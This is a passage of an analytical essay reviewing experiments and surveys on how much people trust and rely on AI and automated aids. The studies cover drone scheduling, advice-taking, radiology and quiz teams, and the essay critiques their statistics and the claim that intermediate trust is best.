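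Even within the model, this is poor support for one moderate level of trust that suits every system. The best rate was about 4.5 interventions every two minutes for operators who become overloaded when busy half the time, and about 6 for those who can cope until they are busy 90% of the time. When Clare simulated a scheduler that needs time to settle after each intervention, coverage dropped sharply once initial trust fell below 50%, so more trust was safer. The best level also depends on the designer's goal. Keeping half of all operators below the 70% workload limit throughout the mission would require initial trust of 80% to 100%.

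Both sides of the simulated peak rest on assumptions that may not hold. At high trust, the model assumes that operators slow the search by creating very few search tasks. By the formula above, an operator whose trust stayed at 100% would cover only about 47% of the area, but the real operator who accepted everything covered 56.2%. At low trust, the fall in performance depends on operators being overloaded. Another experiment with the same simulator, which gave operators more to do, provides some evidence for this. Operators whom the system prompted to review schedules every 30 seconds were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission, and did no better than those prompted every 45 seconds. But that experiment varied the prompts rather than trust, and performance levelled off rather than fell.

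### Priming operators with other people's opinions

Clare then tested the model on 48 people, nearly all students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who flew two missions each. After a tutorial, a third of them read six comments from earlier users who liked the scheduler. Another third read six comments from users who disliked it, including "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The rest read no comments. Psychologists call this kind of preparation priming.

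To predict the results, Clare had to estimate how much the comments would change trust. Users who made the positive comments had been 12% more satisfied with the scheduler's plans than the average user, and those who made the negative ones had been 23% less satisfied. Clare assumed that readers' initial trust would shift by the same percentages from a baseline of 88%, the value that made the model fit the earlier experiment.

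| Priming | Initial trust assumed in the model | Predicted area covered | Actual area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 68% | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| None | 88% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Positive | 99% | 60.3% | 62.4% |

All three assumed trust levels are above the simulated peak, so the model predicted that less trust would be better across the whole range tested. Even results that matched this prediction perfectly would have confirmed only the declining side of the inverted U.

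The result did not match the prediction. Priming had no detectable effect on the area covered (F(2,41) = 0.016, p = 0.984). If priming truly had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 98% of the time. The sample was small, but the result is still informative, because the standard deviations Clare reports put the advantage of negative over positive priming between about −6 and +7 percentage points, below the predicted 8.3.

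One reason may be that the comments changed trust less than Clare had assumed. Operators rated their trust in the scheduler from 1 to 7 every two minutes during the missions. The positive group's ratings were 14.9% higher than those of the group that read nothing and 24.2% higher than the negative group's. In the model, the difference between the positive and negative groups was about 45%. Negative comments didn't significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing, so the three conditions produced only two distinguishable levels of trust. By the end of the experiment, a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference between any of the groups.

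Clare also tried to lower trust by widening the performance gap. Half the operators saw a graph comparing their progress with a line for the best earlier missions, and the other half saw a line for the worst. The model predicted that the higher line would raise expectations, reduce trust and increase coverage from 62.7% to 67.5%. Instead, operators who saw it lowered their expectations and lost confidence in their own performance, while their trust in the scheduler stayed about the same. They covered 63.2% of the area, and the others covered 62.8%.

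### The result for frequent gamers

In the abstract of the journal version, *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2015), Clare, Cummings and Repenning report that priming gamers to trust the scheduler less improved performance by 10%, but they leave out that priming had no effect on coverage in the whole sample.

The 10% comes from the 18 operators who played computer or video games at least once a week. The five who had read negative comments covered 66.0% of the area on average, compared with 59.6% for the six who had read positive comments. This difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), and the p-value is probably too low because Clare seems to have treated each person's two missions as independent. Clare hadn't predicted a different result for gamers, and looked at them separately after finding that they used the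 interface faster and were unevenly split between the groups shown the two graph lines.

The gamers' behaviour fits the model. Those who read negative comments reported less trust, asked for new schedules more often and created more search tasks, but were not significantly busier overall. Among the other operators, priming changed reported trust but had no significant effect on behaviour or coverage. Clare suggests that gamers were prone to overtrust, since they started with higher trust than the other operators, or that the negative comments reminded them of habits learned from games.

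But if negative priming really helped the gamers, it may have hurt the other operators. With 16 operators in each group, the averages imply that the others covered about 61.5% after negative comments and 64.1% after positive ones. This difference is small enough to be chance, but it cancels out the gamers' advantage in the full sample. It seems just as likely to me that the gamer result is partly due to chance in how the data were split.

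The trust ratings also don't fully support the abstract's wording. Gamers who read negative comments didn't trust the scheduler significantly less than gamers who read nothing, so most of the gap in trust between the two comment groups came from positive comments raising it. The negative comments also described specific faults, such as vehicles sitting idle while tasks went unassigned, and an operator who knows about a fault can watch for it. Any benefit could therefore have come partly from operators getting better at telling the scheduler's good decisions from its bad ones, rather than from lower trust.

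### What area covered leaves out

Negative priming made performance worse on another measure. In 11 of the 32 missions flown by the negative group, operators destroyed a friendly target, or a hostile one before the rules allowed it. This happened in 3 of the other 64 missions, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Clare's preferred explanation is that these operators had less attention to spare and missed or misread their instructions. They did take 61% longer than the positive group to answer a message in the fifth minute and 46% longer in the eleventh. The evidence is mixed, though, because the negative group wasn't significantly busier overall, and the operators who had read nothing were just as slow in the eleventh minute.

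The best level of trust could depend on what counts as good performance. None of the three conditions was clearly better for coverage, but the condition with negative comments was worse than the other two for wrongful attacks.

Clare found more encouraging evidence for the model by comparing the best and worst missions, regardless of how the operators had been primed. Operators in the 17 best missions, which averaged 75.6% coverage, began with lower trust and kept it about the same. Those in the 15 worst, which averaged 49.6%, began with higher trust and gradually lost it. Clare concludes that the successful operators recognised the scheduler's weaknesses early, while the others recognised them too late to recover.

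This comparison was not randomized, so differences in trust may not have caused the differences in performance. Operators in the worst missions may have lost trust because the search was going badly, and skilled operators may have both noticed the scheduler's faults and searched well. If high initial trust were the main problem, the positive comments, which raised it, should have reduced coverage in the whole sample.

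### Telling people to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether a warning helps people when an AI's advice gets worse. They ran four experiments, two in a laboratory and two online, with a total of 131 people. Participants sorted either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated ones. They first sorted 216 items alone, then sorted them again on another day with what they believed was advice from an AI. The researchers had generated the advice themselves, and it was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks, then about 75%, 60% and 45%, and about 90% again in the last three.

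All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. One group also read that some errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition was a useful guide to the other errors. This group was told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Peters and Scharlau report.

| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
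|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Followed wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| Correct answers with advice | 79.2% | 79.4% |

The instruction made almost no difference. Peters and Scharlau's main analysis used d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart regardless of any general preference for one answer. On this measure, the sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice than the neutral group. It also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only the laboratory experiment with shapes showed the expected benefit.

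The instruction didn't clearly lower trust, so we can't conclude from this result that lower trust doesn't help. The two groups' ratings of trust and distrust were too similar to tell apart. The negative comments in Clare's study had also failed to clearly lower trust, and Clare suggests that people may raise their trust because of what they hear but need to work with a system before they lower it. It's unclear whether experience lowered trust in this experiment, because Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that trust rose after the advice got worse, but in their discussion that it fell.

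The study's results also help explain why a fixed amount of caution works poorly when the quality of advice changes. Participants were right about 66% of the time alone and 79% with advice, no better than the 80% they would have scored by accepting all of it. If they had followed the AI in every block where it was at least 75% accurate and ignored it in the two worst blocks, they would have been right about 83% of the time. To do that, they would have had to notice when the advice became worse than their own judgement, and they couldn't have learned when that was from a general warning at the start.

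Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers on chatbots, which warn that answers may be wrong. They mention a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance. That disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout, whereas Peters and Scharlau's warning appeared only at the start.

Their data also contain a hint of the trade-off behind the inverted U. Participants who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). But these participants came to their own level of trust, so the correlations don't show what effect changing it would have.

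### Why two or three levels of trust cannot trace a curve

An experiment that compares only two levels of trust cannot show whether performance peaks at an intermediate level. Suppose performance follows an inverted U that peaks at a trust rating of 4 out of 7. An experiment that compares ratings of 2 and 3 will find that more trust is better, one that compares 5 and 6 will find that less is better, and one that compares 3 and 5 may find no difference. Each result could also occur if there were no peak.

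The effect of raising trust also depends on how reliable the AI is. Clare describes a 2008 experiment by Rice and colleagues, who showed people positive or negative images of automation before they identified targets with an automated aid. The positive images made people faster and more accurate, but the aid was always right, so no level of trust could be too high.

If an experiment tests a third level of trust and the middle group clearly does best, performance can't be rising or falling all the way, but the result still doesn't locate the peak. If groups with trust ratings of 2, 4 and 6 score 60, 65 and 60, a symmetrical curve through those points peaks at 4, but a lopsided curve that reaches 70 at a rating of 5 fits them equally well. Fitting a parabola can't test the shape, because a parabola will pass exactly through any three such points.

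The three levels of trust must also differ in practice and lie on both sides of the peak. Clare's experiment met neither requirement. Its three conditions produced only two levels of trust, and the assumed levels were all on the same side of the simulated peak. Averages can also hide a peak. If some people do best with low trust and others with high trust, as the split between gamers and other operators might suggest, the group average can be almost flat.

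A convincing test would need perhaps five levels of trust, spread across the scale and confirmed by ratings. It would have to repeat them with AIs of different reliability to tell whether performance peaks at a fixed level of trust or where trust matches the AI's reliability. It would also need far more people. Coverage in Clare's experiment had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With that much variation and one mission per operator, the test would need about 140 operators per level to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two levels, or 700 operators for five levels with a single AI.

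## Whether people and teams with middling trust do best

Clare tried to set people's trust in AI. Researchers can instead measure the trust people already have, which lets them cover much more of the range with one questionnaire. But they lose experimental control, because people who trust AI to different degrees also differ in skill, experience and the quality of the AI they use. Some of these studies have found that performance peaks at intermediate trust, while others have found that it rises with trust, falls with trust or is almost unrelated to it.

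### How to test for an inverted U

The usual method is to fit a parabola to each person's trust T and performance:

performance = a + bT + cT²

If c is negative, the curve bends downwards. Simonsohn (2017) complains in *Two-lines* that researchers typically check only whether this squared term is statistically significant. But a curve can bend downwards without falling anywhere on the trust scale. Its slope is b + 2cT, so it peaks at T = −b/(2c). With b = 1.5 and c = −0.1, the peak is at 7.5, beyond the end of a seven-point scale. The slope shrinks from 1.3 at a rating of 1 to 0.1 at a rating of 7 but stays positive, so more trust is better across the whole scale.

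Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, set a stricter standard. The fitted slope must be positive at the lowest trust level in the data and negative at the highest, and both slopes must be statistically significant. Researchers can also check that the whole confidence interval for the turning point lies within the observed range of trust.

This standard still assumes that the true relation is a parabola. Suppose that performance rises until trust reaches 4 and then stays level, and that equal numbers of people give each rating.

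| Trust rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True performance | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Best-fitting parabola | 54.6 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 69.6 |

The parabola peaks at 5.75 and then falls, although nobody in the example does worse by trusting more. With enough people, the parabola would also pass Lind and Mehlum's test. Simonsohn (2018) warns in *Two Lines* that in some scenarios the parabola gives a false positive every time.

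His alternative is to fit two straight lines, one for low trust and one for high trust, and check that the first rises and the second falls. An early version on the blog Data Colada divided the data at the parabola's peak. In the example, the second line would then cover ratings 6 and 7 and be flat, so the test would correctly find no inverted U. The test doesn't locate the peak precisely, and it needs a reasonable number of people on both sides of the split.

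This problem has already appeared in research on AI. Simonsohn criticised a paper on AI involvement and creativity for assuming that a fitted parabola showed the true shape of the relation between them.

### The survey that found one

Lin et al. surveyed 269 senior innovation managers who knew AI well and found an inverted-U relationship between trust in AI and digital innovation, with innovation highest at intermediate trust. They explain the curve as the net effect of a benefit they call "technology-driven" and a harm they call the "wicked curse". The two would produce this curve if the benefit grew steadily with trust while the harm grew at an increasing rate.

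The curve was flatter where intellectual capital was high and steeper where tasks were complex, and better data moved its turning point to the right. If one moderate level of trust were best for every AI, the turning point should not move. An AI working from better data probably deserves more trust, so this shift fits the matching claim better than the fixed-level claim.

Lin et al.'s abstract reports the shape but not the turning point or the slopes on either side, and the strength of the finding depends on both. Managers who know AI well may mostly trust it, which would leave few people on one side of the peak. If only 40 of the 269 were to the right of the peak, the correlation between trust and innovation among them would have to be about −0.43, fairly strong for a survey, for the decline to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance.

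Managers reported both their own trust and their own results, which creates further problems. A manager in an optimistic mood may rate everything generously, but that would make results appear to rise with trust, so it is unlikely to explain the downturn. The limited rating scale is more worrying, because managers with high trust may already rate innovation near the top. The relation would then flatten, and a fitted parabola can show a fall where the data are flat, as in the table above.

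Like any trust rating, a manager's answer also doesn't show whether the trust was deserved, so managers whose trust was above the peak level weren't necessarily overtrusting their AI. They might work at firms that had only just adopted AI, where hopes were high but there was little innovation to report yet.

Research on trust between people offers a precedent. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso found that people with intermediate trust in others had the highest incomes. They argue that people who trust too much get cheated and people who trust too little miss profitable opportunities, so those whose beliefs are close to the population's average trustworthiness do best. This is the matching claim applied to people, and it means the peak depends on how trustworthy the population is. Langfred (2004) studied 71 self-managing teams of business students and found that high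 trust hurt performance only when members also worked with a lot of autonomy. Members of high-trust teams were reluctant to monitor one another, and in highly autonomous teams this left errors uncaught.

### When the AI is better than its users, and when it is worse

Two lines of research seem to disagree about whether people should rely on AI more or less. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how good the AI was.

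In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) report six studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness with advice from a more accurate AI. *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), a conference paper by the same four researchers, details two such experiments. The participants were 257 students at South Korean business schools. Each rated 30 companies over three sessions, on a scale from 1 (best) to 20. They gave a first rating, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own if they said they accepted the advice. In the second experiment, they also saw the company's rating from the previous year.

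Participants accepted the advice in only 2,520 of 7,710 cases, about a third. Lee and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (keeping the first rating) to 1 (adopting the AI's). An increase from 0 to 1 was associated with a final rating 3.2 categories closer to the company's actual rating in the first experiment and 2.2 categories closer in the second. The AI's own typical error was about 2.5 categories. A model that pooled the two experiments gave a smaller effect, about 1.1 categories for people who hadn't seen the previous year's rating, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

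In the later studies, greater reliance was associated with greater accuracy in every model, according to *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' own summary for the *Journal of Management Studies*. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

This is good evidence that these people relied on the AI too little, but weak evidence against a peak. The 2022 analysis fitted only a straight line for reliance, which can't rise and then fall. Nobody deferred completely to the AI, and most people settled between their own rating and the AI's. The advice-weight parabola would also look like a rising line if most people stayed well below its peak.

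Part of the link may not be an effect of reliance. Among participants who accepted the advice, those whose first rating was close to the AI's moved proportionally further towards it. Companies on which the person and the AI nearly agree are probably easier to rate, so ratings of them would be more accurate regardless of reliance. The 2022 experiments also recorded only behaviour, not trust as an attitude, so participants who kept their first rating may have been confident in themselves rather than distrustful of the AI.

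Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found the opposite pattern, with sceptics doing better. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the errors on those that real language models make. Each worker checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards their score, and the suggestions for four of those seven were wrong.

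A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. The half with less favourable attitudes were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

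The test favoured suspicion because the AI was wrong in four cases out of seven. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected every answer would have scored 57%. The workers averaged roughly 67%. The next table uses invented figures for a sceptic who catches ten percentage points more of the AI's errors than an enthusiast does, but also rejects ten points more of its correct answers.

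| | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy, AI right 3 times in 7 | Accuracy, AI right 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 70% | 25% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Enthusiast | 60% | 15% | 70.7% | 82.5% |

The sceptic is slightly ahead with the poor AI and well behind with the good one, though neither person changes how they work. When the two differences are equal, as here, the sceptic wins only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. So Beck and colleagues' result holds for an AI as bad as the one they simulated, but it doesn't show that sceptics would do better with a reliable AI. At the simulated AI's error rate, low trust was also calibrated.

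In their experiment, the first three suggestions were randomly set to be either all right or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the next seven. That result fits poorly with the idea that people adjust their trust to the AI. The workers may have judged each table on its own, or their opinion of AI may have been too settled for three examples to change it.

### People who know how good the AI is

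If the matching claim is right, people whose trust fits the AI's reliability should perform better than people whose trust doesn't, whatever the level. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested this directly. They had 155 students screen X-ray images with help from an automated screener whose reliability changed over time, and measured calibration in three ways:

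- how accurately the student judged the screener's reliability at one point in time
- how well that judgement followed changes in reliability
- how well the student's trust followed those changes

Only the first measure was significantly related to performance and to detecting the screener's failures. Together, the three measures explained 9% of the variation in performance and 4% of the variation in failure detection, equivalent to correlations of about 0.3 and 0.2. Calibration therefore seems to have helped a little, but other factors accounted for most of the difference between good and poor screeners.

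The discrimination claim could explain this weak relation. A student who knows that the screener is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which images it gets wrong. When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the law-school admission experiment, they similarly found that nearly all the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases. But the X-ray study tested students on a single task, and the relation might be stronger where users have more freedom to decide what to delegate.

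The questionnaires may also be partly at fault. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), one group did a colour-identification task with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100%, and another group did it with an aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 50%. The groups' reported trust did not differ at any stage, but their dependence on the aid followed its reliability.

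*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a follow-up in which participants got immediate feedback on their performance. Performance again rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but reported trust declined in both groups, even the one whose aid was becoming more reliable.

These participants responded sensibly to changes in the aid, but their trust ratings didn't reflect those changes. A plot of their performance against their ratings would show little or no relation. It would be safer to conclude from this that a rating given during the task is a poor record of how a person is using the aid than that trust doesn't matter. This makes it hard to interpret either a performance peak at middling trust scores or the absence of one.

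### When performance changes trust

Trust can also result from performance. The clearest example is a study of teams that flew a simulated drone, which McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) report in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*. The 2019 conference version, *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes the set-up. Each of the 22 teams had a navigator and a photographer, who worked with what they believed was an artificial pilot but was really a trained experimenter typing with a restricted vocabulary. The teams flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, in which the researchers staged failures of the displays and of the pilot. The participants answered 25 questions about trust after the fourth and tenth missions.

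Low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than medium- and high-performing teams did. Trust in the pilot fell over time in all three groups.

This finding is still compatible with middling trust being best, because McNeese and colleagues sorted teams by performance and then compared their trust, which can hide an inverted U. Suppose that trust ratings of 2, 4 and 6 lead to scores of 60, 70 and 60, with equal numbers of teams at each rating. The low scorers then have an average trust of 4, the same as the high scorers. In the actual study, the low scorers trusted less on average, so distrustful teams probably made up most of that group, but it could have included some overtrusting teams. The study had only 22 teams, divided into three groups, so a couple of overtrusting teams would be hard to notice.

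The timing of the questionnaires matters even more, because both came after missions that had already gone well or badly. A team that kept missing its targets had an obvious reason to think less of its pilot. Low- and medium-performing teams also reported lower trust in their human teammates, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected how the whole exercise went. Poor relations between the two people could also have caused both the low trust and the low scores.

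Trust in the pilot generally fell, and for good reason. The researchers had arranged for the pilot to misunderstand messages, and in the last ten minutes of the final mission a simulated cyber-attack sent the drone towards enemy territory while the pilot denied it.

An experiment can rule out reverse causation for part of the causal chain. In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 126 people wrote popular astronomy articles with either a human partner or an AI built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The partner sometimes left out information and was sometimes ambiguous. When the AI left out information, trust in the team fell, and lower trust was associated with slower communication and worse performance. Teams with more trust also coped better with ambiguous messages.

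Chen and Zhang controlled the misunderstandings but not trust itself, so the misunderstandings could have caused the loss of trust. But the AI's omissions could also have lowered trust and performance separately, because missing information makes an article harder to write whether or not the writer loses faith in their partner. The study's design therefore can't establish that the omissions hurt performance by lowering trust, which is how Chen and Zhang interpret the result.

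### When people use different AIs

Differences in AI quality can also hide a peak when a study covers people who use different systems, as a survey of managers from many firms does. For example, three firms might have AIs that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. Employees at each firm have the level of trust that works best with their AI, say ratings of 2, 4 and 6, and would do worse with more or less, so performance follows an inverted U within each firm. A survey of all three firms would still show performance rising steadily with trust, because the people with the highest trust also have the best AI.

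So if performance rises with trust in a mixed sample, that is no evidence against the matching claim, and may even be what we would expect if the claim is true. Conversely, if the employees with the highest trust happened to work with heavily advertised but mediocre systems, the survey would show an inverted U even though more trust within a single firm might make no difference. Lin et al.'s finding about data quality helps distinguish these possibilities, because it allows the peak to vary with one of the things that determine how good an AI is. An independent record of each AI's accuracy would distinguish them more reliably.

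None of these studies has every feature a good test needs. Beck and colleagues asked about attitudes a week before the task, so the task itself could not have affected the answers, and they knew exactly how often the AI was wrong. But they asked about AI in general, and every scored table came from the same unreliable source. The credit-rating researchers also knew how good their AI was, but few of their participants relied on it heavily enough to show whether accuracy falls at high reliance. A better study would ask people how much they trust a particular AI after a short trial but before the main task, and fit two lines for each of several AIs.

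## What is lost when people trust the AI too little

In the credit-rating experiments by Lee and colleagues, students rejected two thirds of the advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. A habit like this lowers performance. Suppose, for example, that a person is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those.

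The person answers first, treats that answer as the default, and gives the AI's advice less weight than its record deserves when the two disagree. They can't compromise on a yes-or-no question, so they end up overriding the AI. If they keep their own answer in a random half of the disagreements, they lose 13.5 right answers on average and avoid 3.5 wrong ones, which leaves them with 80 right instead of 90. They may also spend time rechecking, which is wasted if it never changes an answer. The loss grows as AI improves. With an AI that is right 80 times in 100, the same habit would lead to a net loss of only five right answers.

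### General discounting and algorithm aversion

People discount advice from other people too. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical advice weight of 0.3 in earlier research, which began with human advisers. Someone who moves 30% of the way towards every piece of advice can have the same average weight as someone who ignores seven pieces in ten and fully adopts the other three.

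One form of undertrust is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave it this name in *Algorithm Aversion*, where participants decided whether to tie their incentives to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. The paper's explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

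So someone who gives an untried AI a weight of 0.3 is not necessarily averse to algorithms, because they might give a colleague the same weight. To demonstrate this kind of aversion, a researcher has to compare how people react to seeing an algorithm make an error with how they react to seeing a human make the same one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, also cites evidence of a broader reluctance. In a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors.

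Later findings are mixed. In their 2019 paper *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that the people they studied preferred algorithmic to human judgement. Yu and colleagues found that an automated system's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it. Love and colleagues suggest an explanation for this asymmetry that does not depend on any special dislike of machines. One wild recommendation disproves the belief that a machine is always close to the truth, but one good recommendation is only weak evidence against the belief that it is erratic, because an erratic machine is sometimes right.

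Reluctance can also fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. At first, they rejected 30% of the cases it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, although they had presumably seen it make mistakes. Some still rejected about half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all.

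These figures measure agreement, so we can't tell from them how many of the early rejections were mistakes. Patient mortality did not change. The study also found that radiologists with moderate AI engagement agreed with the software most often, but accuracy may not follow the same inverted U.

### Averaging with the machine

Love and colleagues tested how people combine their own estimates with a machine's. They had 89 people judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display. After each first estimate, participants usually saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate and then learned the true answer. The recommendations were accurate at first, became much worse for 20 trials, and then recovered.

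The table gives errors in percentage points. I estimated the best weights using the formula for averaging two estimates, assuming participants' errors follow a bell curve.

| | Accurate machine | Inaccurate machine | Accurate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the person's first estimate | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.75 |
| Error of the recommendation | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.75 |
| Advice weight people used | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
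| Best advice weight | about 0.95 | about 0.29 | about 0.94 |
| Error of the final estimate | 1.58 | 2.75 | 1.79 |

When the machine was accurate, participants could have cut their final error by more than half by adopting every recommendation. On average, they gave the inaccurate machine's recommendations about the right weight.

Love and colleagues then asked whether people move proportionally more or less toward a recommendation when it is far from their own estimate. Most did neither consistently. A weighted average with the same weight at any distance best described 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two accurate phases, but only 36 in both.

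A rule like this gives a strong AI too little weight and a weak one too much if the person doesn't adjust the weight. Someone who always splits the difference gives too little weight to the AI in the earlier averaging example, whose typical error was half the person's. If the AI's typical error is instead twice the person's, say 20 against 10, and the errors are independent, the best weight for the AI is 0.2. Splitting the difference then gives a typical error of 11.2, which is worse than the person's error of 10 without the AI.

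The participants avoided most of this second problem because they gave the machine's recommendations less weight once they saw its errors. If they had kept the weight at 0.57, the inaccurate recommendations would have been worth almost nothing to them. But they needed the feedback to adjust. On the first bad trial, before they could know that anything had changed, they still gave the recommendation a weight of about 0.5.

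The last column shows that their lost trust made their final estimates worse than at the start, even though their own first estimates were better and the machine was just as good. Some of that caution was sensible, since a machine that has failed for 20 trials might fail again. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person sooner.

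### Radiologists who moved towards the AI and gained nothing

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, a task close to their normal work. The radiologists read them with and without the patient's clinical history, and with and without predictions from CheXpert, an algorithm published in 2019. The researchers scored each reading against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

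CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their assessments moved about 18% closer to the algorithm's and took about 4% longer, but on average were no more accurate. Giving them the clinical history, which CheXpert did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise a probability:

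log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log odds)

An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only the new part of the AI's evidence. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, close to the estimate from ChatBench. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people underweighted AI recommendations in a separate experiment.

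But underweighting alone can't explain why the radiologists gained nothing. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who gives their own evidence its full weight and merely underweights the AI's can only benefit from seeing it. They adjust their judgment in the right direction but by too little, so they miss some of the benefit, but whenever the AI does change their decision, the new decision is the one an ideal reasoner would make.

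The harm came from the radiologists double-counting evidence that they shared with the AI, which is the mistake that Kong and colleagues modelled. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a disease at 30%. If the disease is usually rarer than that, the prediction looks like new evidence for it, but it may be based on a shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist has already taken into account. When CheXpert's predictions were in this uncertain range, the radiologists tended to raise their own probabilities where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Their accuracy fell on these cases, which cancelled out the gains on cases where the AI was confident that there was no disease.

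Most of the loss came from double-counting, according to a rough estimate from the model's results. The radiologists' average error was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perfect use of the AI would have reduced it by about 0.08, and a simulated radiologist who underweighted the AI but did not double-count would have achieved about 0.05 of that reduction. The simulation probably understates the loss from underweighting, however, because it used a b of 0.53 instead of 0.26.

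These radiologists may not have distrusted the AI at all. They had read about its performance and seen 50 examples of its output, and in a survey at the end only 16% said it was inaccurate. They still relied on it too little, perhaps partly because they misjudged their own ability. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

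### Missed help in a quiz tournament

Underreliance was much rarer in *AI, Take the Wheel*, which studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI agents, and then gave a final answer. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI suggestions would have given a score of 77.6%.

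The researchers counted two kinds of mistake:

- Teams missed help in 3.9% of the 998 cases in which their first answer was wrong and a correct AI answer was available. This counts only teams that kept their first answer, so it leaves out those that switched to the wrong suggestion.
- The AI misled teams in 1.7% of the 666 cases in which their first answer was right.

These percentages are of different groups, and they amount to about 39 missed opportunities and 11 misled answers. The comparison also overstates the teams' resistance to bad advice, because in many of the 666 cases both AIs were right and could not have misled anyone. When the two AIs disagreed, the rates were closer, at 6.2% for missed help and 4.5% for being misled. The group sizes are also uncertain, because 998 and 666 add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the study reports.

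The missed opportunities were concentrated in a few situations, which overlap in the table below.

| Team's first answer was wrong and… | Cases | Kept the wrong answer | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| the team was unsure | 820 | 1.1% | 9 |
| the team was confident | 178 | 16.9% | 30 |
| one AI agreed with it | 31 | 64.5% | 20 |

The last row accounts for about half of all the missed opportunities, although it covers only 31 cases. In those cases, one AI had given the team the right answer, but the other had confirmed the team's mistake. The teams relied too little on the first AI and too much on the second, so telling them to trust AI more in general might not have helped.

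### When the person or the AI is better alone

Across many experiments, the result of combining people and AI has depended on which was better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.5 is a medium-sized difference.

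| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
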